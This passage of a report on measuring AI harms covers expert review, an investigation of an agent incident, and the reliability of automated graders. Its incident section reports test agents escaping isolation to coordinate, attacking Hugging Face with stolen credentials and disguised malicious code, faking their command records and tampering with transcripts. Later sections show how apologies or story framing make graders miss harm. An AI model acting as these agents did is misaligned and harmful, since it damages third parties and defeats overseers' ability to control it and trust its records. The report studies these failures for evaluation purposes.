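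A program can reasonably count claims and look them up. The count could also help testers screen new models between experiments if they keep to short text conversations about policy with similar people. To learn about votes, spoken conversation or months of daily use, they would need to measure people again.

### Outputs that take an expert to judge

A summary of a colonoscopy report can read well and still leave out the number of polyps. The AI Verify Foundation uses this example to explain what subject experts contribute to testing. A standard quality score may weight every key fact in the source equally, so a summary that gets 19 of 20 key facts right scores 95% whether the missing fact is the polyp count or the appointment time. A doctor can say that the missing polyp count makes the summary useless.

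Experts also have to decide what a measure means. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source supports everything in the summary, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. Suppose a summary says a patient has stopped taking aspirin, but the records never mention aspirin. The statement fails under the first definition and passes under the second. A developer might not notice the choice, but a clinician would know which definition is safe for the purpose.

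Asking ordinary readers whether a reply seems accurate is clearly a bad way to find errors in a subject they don't know. In the persuasion experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Professional graders would presumably do better, since the participants were having a conversation rather than checking facts.

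Experts worked on every stage of the Singapore pilot. They helped choose which risks to test and how to measure them, labelled test data or wrote the examples used to generate it, checked the automated graders, and interpreted the results. According to the AI Verify Foundation, organisations widely accept the need to involve experts early but underestimate how much expert time this takes. Access to experts was a problem in four of the 17 tests, and experts often lacked software that a non-technical person could use comfortably. One participating firm recommends that experts record a reason with every "fail", partly so that developers can use the reasons to improve an LLM judge.

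The foundation concludes that evaluation by humans alone doesn't scale, and at least 10 of the 17 tests combined human review with an LLM judge. But the foundation did not see the test results. It drew its lessons from observing how the firms worked and from what they reported, so we can't use them to determine how often an LLM judge makes a mistake that an expert would catch.

Changi General Hospital's test shows that much of the grading can be automated once an expert has supplied reference answers. The hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends how to monitor each patient. The original plan was to compare its final output with an expert's answers, using a language model to score the summary. The testing firm, Softserve, added two checks that used ordinary scripts instead of an LLM judge. One compared the facts the application had extracted with the expert's version.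 The other ran the facts through the decision tree in the standard medical guideline and compared the resulting recommendation with the application's.

A script can safely compare an extracted polyp count with the correct one or follow a fixed decision tree. An expert has to write the answer key, which testers can reuse each time the application changes, but the script will repeat any mistake in the key. Clinicians disagree about some cases, so a second doctor needs to review the first one's answers. Patients whose circumstances the guideline doesn't cover still need a doctor's judgment.

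### New and serious events

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had a rubric for an event like this, and it was serious enough that OpenAI, Hugging Face and the public needed findings that somebody would take responsibility for.

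METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes work by two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

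The investigators read many of the messages and selected passages from many transcripts. AI agents picked out most of those passages, OpenAI researchers suggested some, and others were chosen at random. The investigators also interviewed nine researchers at OpenAI. Software did most of the sorting. Pattern-matching rules grouped the messages by type, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a particular behaviour such as deceiving humans. It explained each passage it selected and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents followed up on the results and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

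METR reports that an early search for deception missed agents that had learned to fake the record of their own commands. After the investigators learned of some examples, they added a search for tampering, and follow-up work on its results identified 96 transcripts with faked commands. The added search still missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

The results also depended on how the model interpreted a category. METR estimates that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. Another search returned ten cases of agents considering whether to alert a human, but only three to six were real.

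In its summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but says that METR might have missed it.

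The investigators could search only the transcripts they had. They started with about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by looking for signs of the intrusion. They suspected that this set was incomplete, so they had an AI agent take 100 random messages from the board and search the transcripts for whoever had written them. The agent found the writer for only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much broader set, and the investigators substantially revised their report.

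They repeated the check on the full set, and this time the AI agent identified a definite or likely author for 99 of 100 messages. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one failure in 100 is compatible with nearly 5% of messages coming from agents missing from the transcripts.

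An AI agent did the tracing, but the investigators had judged the evidence too thin for firm conclusions and asked for more. They also had to tell readers that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report and that they could not run the main model involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes a thorough inquiry needs complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved.

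Some of the work was safe to delegate to AI agents because the investigators could test the answers. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so AI agents wrote software to estimate it from moments when an agent had seen a clock. The investigators hid known times from the software and compared its estimates with them. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, though the largest was about nine hours. They also checked 20 timestamps against OpenAI's records. A summary of why an agent joined the attack can't be tested in a comparable way, so a person needs to read the passages it is based on.

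### When there is too much to read

METR says its investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The reading time alone makes this plausible. A million tokens of English is very roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

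How much people have to read depends on the claim they are checking. To confirm that something happened, they need only the relevant passage and enough context to understand it. In one transcript, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". Software can search millions of lines for a passage like that, and a person can then verify it quickly.

Estimating how common a harm is requires a random sample. If people grade 400 randomly chosen outputs and find that 10% are harmful, the margin of error is about three percentage points, whether the system produced ten thousand outputs or ten million. The consulting firm PwC, which has developed testing tools based on LLM judges, therefore overstates the difficulty when it writes in the Singapore report that getting statistically meaningful results from human assessment is "nearly impossible and impractical".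 Human grading alone does become impractical when harm is rare, because most samples of 400 would then contain no harmful outputs.

Claims that a behaviour is absent are the hardest to check. METR's searches found only rare and weak signs that agents had tried to avoid detection by humans. If people read 300 random passages and found no such attempts, the behaviour could still occur in up to 1% of passages, which might be thousands of passages in a collection this large. An automated search covers the whole collection but can miss the same kind of evidence every time. METR therefore reports what its searches found and says that they can't rule out clearer examples.

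## How automated graders work and where they are reliable

Automated graders range from short programs that search a reply for a phrase to groups of language models that vote on whether the reply is harmful. They use different inputs, apply the definition of harm in different ways and tend to make different mistakes, so a tester who knows how a grader works has a good idea where to look for its errors.

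### Fixed rules and environment checks

Keyword matching is the simplest design. The program counts a reply as harmful if it contains any word on a list. In refusal matching, testers send a system dangerous requests, and the program counts each reply as harmful unless it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". Both methods cost almost nothing to run and always give the same answer for the same text.

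Fixed rules make errors because they ignore what the rest of the reply means. A keyword list will flag a history lesson that quotes a slur and miss an insult in ordinary words. Refusal matching misses harmful replies that include an apology. The two annotators for *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found such replies, in which the model said it couldn't help and then provided other harmful content. Refusal matching also flags harmless replies that contain no refusal, such as gibberish in response to a request for bomb instructions. Fixed rules are reliable when the harm consists of particular text, for example when a reply reveals a password that testers planted in the system's instructions.

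To grade an AI agent, testers can check what changed in the test environment instead of what the agent wrote. They record the state of the files, accounts and databases before the run, and a program compares it with the state afterwards. If an agent asked to tidy a mailbox has also deleted the company's backups, the comparison will show the deletion, however the agent describes its work.

The check covers only what testers thought to compare, though. It would miss an agent that copied confidential files to an outside address and left the originals in place. It can also wrongly attribute a scheduled program's changes to the agent, and it doesn't detect failed attempts. The record has to come from a source the agent can't edit, since METR found agents that had faked records of their own commands.

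### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a model fitted to a large set of labelled examples. It takes a reply, often with the user's request, and returns a label or a probability for each type of harm. Much of its definition of harm comes from its training labels, so testers can't fully change that definition by rewriting a rubric.

Classifiers can do very well on plain questions about whether a model helped with a harmful request. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, with the consensus of human raters on 97 replies. The classifier and the raters agreed on 94.8% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.90. All five disagreements were false alarms by the classifier.

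The errors were spread unevenly, however. In one experimental condition, an altered version of the RWKV-6 model, the classifier put the share of harmful replies at 32.3%, but the human raters called only 1 of 17 replies harmful. Although 17 is a small sample, a true rate of 32.3% would rarely produce so few harmful replies. A classifier can therefore look excellent on average but be badly wrong about one of the systems being compared.

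The measured harm rate also depends on the choice of classifier. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, measured how often models that accept images gave harmful replies in ten languages. Their grader, Qwen-Guard, agreed with human labels on over 92% of 1,280 samples. When they rescored the replies with Llama Guard, the harm rate for one model using a rival to their proposed safety method fell from 12.2% to 2.5%, while the rate for another model using the same rival rose from 12.3% to 15.5%. The proposed method beat the rival in all six comparisons under both classifiers, though once by only 0.04 percentage points. The results are much stronger evidence for the ranking of the two methods than for any particular harm rate.

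### LLM judges: Microsoft's 2023 framework

An LLM judge usually returns a score and a short explanation. Testers can adapt it to a new harm by writing a new rubric, without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) uses Microsoft's framework to show how such a measurement works from start to finish.

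Experts on a harm first write templates for simulated users. In one template, a language model plays a named person who has read about a topic and asks a search chatbot for more information. A program fills in the person's name, the chatbot's name and the topic from a list, such as John, ZBot and the Champions League schedule. The simulated user then holds a conversation with the system under test.

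The experts also write guidelines for the judge, which define the harm, give examples and set a rule for what counts as a defect. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reads each conversation and writes an annotation, and a script extracts the score from it. On a severity scale from 1 to 10, the rule might count every score of 7 or more as a defect. If 30 of 1,000 conversations score 7 or more, the harm rate is 3%. If another 20 score 6, lowering the threshold to 6 raises the rate to 5% without any change in the system.

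Magooda and colleagues tried the framework on three unnamed models. One reproduced song lyrics in 45.8% of the relevant tests, and the other two did so in 17.9%. Rates of violent content were almost the same for all three, at 17.1% to 17.7%. They say all these figures are useful for comparing systems but not for estimating absolute risk.

The only validation in the paper is for groundedness, which is whether an answer follows from the documents the system received. People and GPT-4 each scored 266 examples from 1 (not grounded) to 5 (fully grounded). Their scores matched on 60% of the examples and were within one point of each other on 80.5%. On 6.4%, or about 17 examples, the scores differed by three or four points.

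We can't easily tell whether 60% is good, because Magooda and colleagues did not measure how often two people would agree. If two people matched on 62% of examples, GPT-4 would be about as consistent with them as they were with each other, but it would be a poor substitute if they matched on 90%. The rubric probably caused some of the disagreement. Graders were to give a 5 only to answers that follow from the documents and a 1 to answers that the documents contradict, but they could give any score from 1 to 5 when the documents didn't settle the matter, so two careful people could easily score such an answer differently.

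According to Magooda and colleagues, Microsoft runs agreement experiments for every type of harm before it uses the judge without human labels. They published results only for groundedness, so readers can't tell how many of the conversations GPT-4 marked as violent would have looked violent to people. The agreement figure from OpenAI's mental health reviews compares clinicians with each other, so it doesn't validate an automated grader either.

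An automated grader that raises enough false alarms will measure more harm than there is. Magooda and colleagues saw GPT-4 mark conversations as defects and cite passages that did not exist as justification. They recommend treating the measured amount of harm as a lower bound, because overlooking real harm may have worse consequences than raising a false alarm. That is a reason to be cautious, but it doesn't show that the true amount is at least as high as the measured one.

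### Panels of judges

An LLM judge can give the same conversation different scores on different runs. Magooda and colleagues dealt with this by running the judge several times, for instance five or seven, and taking the most common score. Repetition reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct errors the judge makes the same way every time. A panel of different models can correct some of those errors too.

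*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used three models as judges, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and took the majority verdict. Suppose three such judges each catch 90% of harmful outputs, wrongly flag 3% of harmless ones, and make their errors independently. A majority vote would catch 97% and wrongly flag 0.3%. If one vote were enough to flag an output, the panel would catch 99.9% but wrongly flag 8.7%. Real panels gain less because language models share many of their mistakes.

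Testers can also average the judges' scores. In *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), two judges scored outputs from 1 to 5 on each of twenty safety principles, and an output counted as unsafe if its average on any principle reached 4. Scores of 5 and 3 on one principle were therefore enough to make an output unsafe, but 5 and 2 were not. Averaging can hide an unusual but severe harm that only one judge recognises.

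A panel may also fail to detect that a system has stopped working. The prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language* told the judges to treat incoherent or repetitive text as safe. That is sensible if the question is whether a reply helps a criminal, but it means that damaging a model can lower its harm rate. Li, Hou and colleagues encountered this problem when they altered a model's internal activity to make it safer. One setting reduced the share of unsafe outputs by 65 percentage points, more than any setting they adopted, but they rejected it after reading the replies and finding repetitive and off-topic text.

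### Which harms LLM judges grade well

Two recent studies tested judges on several behaviours at once, which shows where they do well. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for nine behaviours that may encourage users to treat a chatbot as a human companion. The main judge was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Six people labelled 90 replies, with two people to each reply. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the people, and 0.76 between the people themselves. In a second study, with 20 replies for each of the nine behaviours, the kappas were 0.65 and 0.73 respectively.

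*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between chatbots and users in distress, some of whom held delusional beliefs. Five trained annotators scored 180 of the exchanges on three measures of safety and four of empathy, with at least two annotators for most exchanges. Three candidate judges scored the same 180 exchanges. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74 to 0.86 for the safety measures but 0.17 to 0.57 for the empathy measures.

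The kappas in the first four rows of the table come from the 180 replies in the second study by Huang and colleagues, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The alphas in the last four rows come from Aquilina and colleagues, and each is a range over their three judges.

| What the judge had to decide | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply invent a human life for the chatbot? | 0.95 | 0.90 |
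| Does it present the chatbot as having emotions? | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Does it flatter the user? | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Does it defer to the user's doubtful claims? | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Does it direct the user to outside support? | 0.82–0.86 | 0.88 |
| Does it confirm a delusion? | 0.74–0.76 | 0.77 |
| Does it validate the user's emotions? | 0.48–0.55 | 0.40 |
| Does it dismiss the user's emotions? | 0.17–0.29 | 0.27 |

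Automated graders do best when the evidence is a specific statement in the reply, such as a chatbot mentioning its childhood or suggesting that the user call a doctor. They do worse when they have to weigh the reply against something else. To recognise flattery, for example, a grader has to decide how much praise the user's message deserved.

The low scores for empathy arise because people disagree about whether a reply dismisses someone's emotions, which leaves the judge no consistent human standard to match. Writing a clearer rubric or reporting the disagreement would help more than finding a better judge. People largely agree about flattery, so the low scores there come from the judges' errors.

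Comparing judges with each other would not have revealed this. Across the full set of replies, pairs of judges had kappas of 0.68 to 0.82 on flattery, among the highest for any behaviour. Their kappas with people were 0.33 to 0.44. The judges seem to apply a similar standard for flattery that differs from the human one, but the size of the gap is uncertain because people labelled only 20 replies for each behaviour.

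Li, Hou and colleagues report good agreement between automated judges and people on openly dangerous content. They compared their two judges with three people on a sample of 80 outputs, some of them final answers and some the reasoning a model writes before answering. The average kappa between a judge and a person was 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for answers, compared with 0.62 and 0.68 between two people.

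An automated judge may agree with people more than they agree with each other and still be no more accurate than a person. Two people's scores differ partly because both people have quirks. If the judge's scores are close to the average human view, they differ from one person's scores mainly because of that person's quirks.

### How little a small test establishes

Suppose 30 of the 90 outputs in a validation sample are harmful and the grader catches 26 of them. Its sensitivity in the sample is 87%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 95%. Even with no false alarms, a reported harm rate of 1% could mean a true rate anywhere from 1.05% to 1.43%. If the grader caught 260 of 300 harmful outputs instead, the interval would narrow to between 82% and 90%.

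Testing a grader's sensitivity requires enough harmful outputs in the sample. If one output in a thousand is harmful, people could label a thousand random outputs and find only one case to test the grader on.

A large number of scores can also make a test seem bigger than it is. Li, Hou and colleagues describe their validation as covering 1,600 scores, one for each of twenty principles on each of 80 outputs. But if a judge misunderstands an output, several of its twenty scores may be wrong together. Many of the other scores are easy, such as whether a reply about tax fraud damages the environment. The sample is therefore closer to 80 than to 1,600 for learning how the judges handle new outputs.

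### Why balanced samples hide false alarms

Because harmful outputs are rare, testers often add more of them to a validation sample. *When Safety Speaks a Language* used 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses in each language and found about 94% agreement between the panel and people. A balanced sample measures sensitivity efficiently, but its overall agreement figure gives harmless outputs much less weight than they have in ordinary use. Twelve errors among 200 outputs give 94% agreement whether they are all misses or all false alarms, but if they are all false alarms, the grader wrongly flags 12% of harmless outputs.

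*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) compares its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human labels on 375 responses. People labelled 240 harmful and 135 safe. The judge missed 19 of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 12 of the safe ones. Because these errors partly cancelled out, the judge's harm rate was 62.1%, close to the human figure of 64%.

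The judge wrongly flagged 8.9% of the safe responses, which mattered little in a sample where most responses were harmful. With the same error rates on 10,000 outputs, of which 100 were harmful, the judge would flag 92 harmful outputs and about 880 harmless ones. The measured harm rate would be 9.7%, when the true rate was 1%. The test included only 135 safe responses, so the judge's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

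Published error rates can understate how often a judge flags harmless responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) lists a "false positive rate" of 3.7%, calculated by dividing ten false alarms by all 270 responses in the sample. The other published figures imply that only about 75 of the responses were harmless, so the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of them. The judge also missed 26 harmful responses, so the paper concludes that its harm rates are lower bounds. That holds for this sample, in which about 72% of responses are harmful, but if only 1% were harmful, a judge with the same error rates would report a harm rate of about 14%.

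Readers can sometimes work out a minimum false-alarm rate from incomplete figures. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge caught 92–95% of the counselling replies that experts considered harmful, but its kappa with the experts was only 0.33 to 0.39. Overall agreement was at most 86.8%, so the judge disagreed with the experts on at least 13% of replies. Since it missed fewer than 9% of the harmful replies, it must have wrongly flagged more than 13% of the harmless ones.

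A grader that raises no false alarms on 100 harmless outputs could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%, since a grader with that rate would raise none in such a sample about one time in twenty. To test a grader for rare harms, people need to label many more harmless outputs than harmful ones.

### What scale buys

Automated graders make much larger measurements possible. Huang and colleagues collected 91,263 verdicts from their main automated judge. A person working full time at one verdict per minute would need about nine months to produce that many. With an automated judge, developers can repeat the measurement whenever a system changes and apply the same written criteria to every system.

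Grading many responses also averages out random variation. When Huang and colleagues reworded some of their test prompts without changing the meaning, the verdict changed in 71 of 324 comparisons (22%). A violation appeared in 35 of these and disappeared in 36. With this much variation, no single verdict is very dependable, but changes in opposite directions largely cancel out in a rate based on thousands of verdicts.

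A grader's systematic errors don't cancel out. Suppose a system's true harm rate is 2%, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. It will flag 1.8% of all outputs correctly and 2.94% wrongly, so on average it will report a harm rate of 4.74%. The table shows where the reported rate will fall in 95% of measurements.

| Outputs graded | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4%–6.1% |
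| 10,000 | 4.3%–5.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.6%–4.9% |

Grading more outputs makes the result more precise, but the result approaches 4.74% instead of the true rate of 2%. With 100,000 outputs, the narrow range could easily make readers more confident in a number that is more than twice the true rate.

Grader errors of this size occur in practice, and they can also make a system look better than it is. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to rate how well chatbots answered questions about cancer treatment. GPT-5-mini rated 69% of 88 pilot conversations as "Strong", the best category, while two medically trained annotators, after settling their disagreements, rated 48% that way. Grading thousands more conversations would have made the model's figure more precise, but it would not have closed the 21-point gap.

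The same judge's 86.2% agreement rate looks high because it counts a match with either annotator, even when the two annotators disagreed. On the accuracy of medical evidence, the judge matched one annotator on 64.8% of conversations and the other on 62.5%, but it matched at least one of them on 80.7%.

A grader with a systematic error can still compare systems accurately if the error affects them all in much the same way. To check this, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade the replies that Claude Opus 4.6 had graded. All three graders ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 (1 would mean the same order). The violation rates differed much more between graders. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 28.5% when graded by Claude Opus 4.6, 29.3% when graded by Gemini and 41.2% when graded by GPT-5.4.

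Huang and colleagues revised their rubrics until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their reading of each behaviour, so another judge may interpret the same wording differently. Developers who change judges during a series of measurements therefore need to regrade the earlier outputs with the new judge. Otherwise, they could mistake a jump from 28.5% to 41.2% for a change in the system.

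## Errors automated graders make on ordinary outputs

Automated graders make many errors on text that nobody wrote to fool them. A grader's verdict can change with the phrasing habits of the system being graded, the order in which the grader reads two replies, or the language of the conversation, even when the harm is the same. Testers can find these errors by changing one of these features, keeping the meaning fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes.

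### Writing style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on four open-source safety classifiers. They took 100 replies, half of which human raters had labelled harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A human annotator then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time. The table gives the classifiers' errors on the original replies and on the stories.

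| Classifier | Misses among 50 harmful replies: original → story | False alarms among 50 harmless replies: original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 |

A storytelling style tripled the miss rate of HarmBench's classifier, from 12% to 36%, but hardly affected Llama Guard 3. A news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses, from 6 to 12, and bullet points added only one. Storytelling likely increased misses because classifiers learn which patterns accompany harm in their training examples, and harmful instructions inside a narrative resemble those patterns less.

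The test included only 50 harmful replies, so small changes in the number missed could be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier's twelve extra misses are unlikely to be, but WildGuard's five easily could be. Eiras and colleagues also added text designed to mislead the classifiers, and every classifier missed far more harm under at least one such attack.

These classifiers are old, but newer LLM judges also sometimes change their verdicts when a reply is reworded. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 300 replies to requests for advice or decisions in fields such as finance, along with ten rewrites of each reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts on different versions of a reply 78% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85% of the time. The other four judges gave matching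 verdicts 98–99% of the time, mostly because they called nearly everything safe. GPT-4o mini, for example, matched 98.9% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.13.

This is weaker evidence of grader error than the storytelling test. Some rewrites deliberately made the reply's endorsement stronger or weaker, which could reasonably change a safety verdict, and nobody relabelled the rewrites by hand. Testers checking their own grader should relabel the rewrites by hand, because otherwise they can't separate the grader's mistakes from real changes in the text.

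### Apologies and warnings

Language models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so replies that contain an apology are usually safe. An automated grader that has learned this association may rate a reply that apologises and then complies as less harmful than it is.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured how an apology affects the safety judgments of 11 automated graders. They paired each reply with a copy that had an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favored the apologetic copy over the original by 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o favored it by 83. Cohere's Command R Plus was almost unaffected, but the smaller Command R favored the original by 49 points.

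Apologies matter less when the two replies differ in other ways. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also had the judges compare replies from different systems, before and after adding an apology to all of one system's replies. The system's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and moved by more than two points for nine of the 11 judges. A 15-point change is still enough to make a system look much safer than an equally harmful one that doesn't apologise.

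Testing a judge against human labels may not reveal that it is sensitive to irrelevant wording. If 80% of the safe replies in the test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people on most of those replies just by checking for apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher human agreement weren't necessarily less sensitive to irrelevant wording.

Their judges date from 2023 and 2024, but current models still produce the kind of reply that exposes this weakness. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children. When a user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to use a list of nearby Wi-Fi networks to work out where a friend's photo was taken, the model declined and then explained how to do it. Most of that model's failures had this form.

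To catch such replies, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues built a panel of three judges that score each reply from 1 to 5. Each judge sees four similar replies that people have labelled, two acceptable and two unacceptable. The final score is weighted 70% to Claude Opus 4.6, 25% to GPT-5.4 and 5% to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reply fails at 1.7 or above, a threshold low enough to catch replies that decline and then help. The panel agreed with held-out labels from parents at a kappa of 0.55, about the same as the 0.52 between two parents.

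The panel accepted a one-sentence refusal 99.9% of the time when it was submitted for every prompt, so the panel doesn't fail replies just because the prompt is alarming. To test for leniency towards apologies, a tester adds an apology to a harmful reply and keeps the harmful content.

A low threshold can also produce false alarms. One user asked how to find isolated children on a Minecraft server and gain their trust. GPT-5.4 refused, described the plan as grooming, and offered advice on running a server safely, such as keeping all communication on public, moderated channels. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues present this as a harmful turn after a refusal, because the advice follows the structure of the original request. Many parents would probably call it protective. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate of the seven models, at 58%. Replies like this account for much of that rate, so it depends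 heavily on how the rubric treats safe alternatives.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest replacing "which reply is safer?" with narrower questions, such as whether a reply contains misinformation. They did not test this, but an apology in the reply should be less relevant to a narrower question.

### Order and length

The order in which a judge reads two replies can affect which one it prefers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four open-weight judges, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, compare the quality of replies to 194 prompts, reading each pair in both orders. The judges picked a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of cases overall, and Gemma did so in 78.8%.

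Random inconsistency can't explain reversals this frequent. If a judge picks a particular reply with probability p regardless of order, it will name different winners in two independent readings with probability

2 × p × (1 − p),

which is never more than 50%. A higher rate means that the order itself is influencing the verdict. In this study, the judges chose whichever reply came first about 78% of the time.

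These are older models judging general quality, so the exact figures probably won't hold for current safety judges. The order of the replies also affected the safety comparisons by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, though the direction varied by model. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the second reply by 29 points, Llama 3 70B favoured the first by 18, and Command R and one of the Mistral models showed almost no preference for either position.

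The usual fix is to grade every pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the judge's preference changes. This keeps either system from gaining by its position, but if the judge reverses on 55% of pairs, more than half of the data become ties. Awuni and colleagues note that this also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. A grader that scores one output at a time avoids position effects.

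Length is harder to study because longer replies usually say more. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant kept the content constant by having Command R rephrase replies at greater length. Lengthening one system's replies this way changed its win rate by less than 2.5 points under every judge. Length mattered more when judges compared a reply with a longer version of itself. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the shorter version by 25 points, though many researchers expect judges to favour long answers.

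A grader that flags long replies more often may be right to do so. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that unacceptable replies to their prompts were generally longer than acceptable ones, according to both the panel's verdicts and the parents' labels. A model that goes along with a dangerous request has more to write than one that refuses. If testers adjusted the scores to remove any connection with length, the scores would miss some of the harm.

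### Preference for a model's own text

Judges also tend to favour text that they or closely related models wrote. This tendency is easy to overstate, because a good model's high ratings of its own answers may be deserved.

Awuni and colleagues show how much differences in reply quality can distort estimates of a judge's preference for its own model family. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's replies 16 points more than other families' replies, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi's. But Qwen's replies were the strongest in the study and Yi's were the weakest, so it is better to compare different judges on the same replies. Qwen's replies got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges favoured their own family by about 7.6 points, and the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points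 across all four families.

The judges probably favored text from their own model family because it was more familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, or piece of text, and the judges gave their own family's text about twice the probability per token that they gave other text. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference in their statistical model, the estimated family preference shrank by 61%. Some preference remained, and they don't claim that familiarity causes the preference.

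*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model judging medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. Removing the rubric did not weaken the bias, which suggests that rewriting the rubric won't fix it.

Self-preference varies by model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in OpenAI's GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly any in two older Claude models, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than expected. The bias matters mainly when scores are close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by 0.02, about the size of the bias, so their scores couldn't show which was better.

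Testers can choose a judge from a different family than the systems under test, or a panel with equal numbers of judges from each family. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a family-balanced panel altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes.

All three studies measured judgments of quality, but in harm measurement the same bias could make a grader miss more harm in replies from a related model. Claude Opus 4.6 had 70% of the weight on the child-safety panel, and the two Claude models in that test had the lowest failure rates, 2.3% and 7.0%. They may really be safer, since the next-best model failed 21.7% of the time and a bias of a few points wouldn't explain that gap. Comparing the panel's labels with human labels separately for each model would show directly whether the panel misses more harm in the Claude replies.

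### Violence and regulated advice

Judges are more consistent about some subjects than others. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the 300 replies about regulated advice and automated decisions with 56 replies to queries about violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. Their six judges answered six yes/no questions about each reply, including whether it was safe and whether it was a refusal.

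The researchers measured self-consistency by translating the English replies into five other languages and checking whether each judge gave the translations the same verdicts. They measured agreement between judges by giving all six the same text. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for both.

| | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge across six languages, "safe?" | 0.09 to 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.80 |
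| Different judges in English, "safe?" | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Different judges in English, "refusal?" | 0.40 | 0.90 |

(The top-left range leaves out GPT-4o mini, which called every advice reply safe or every one unsafe in all six languages, so alpha has no value.)

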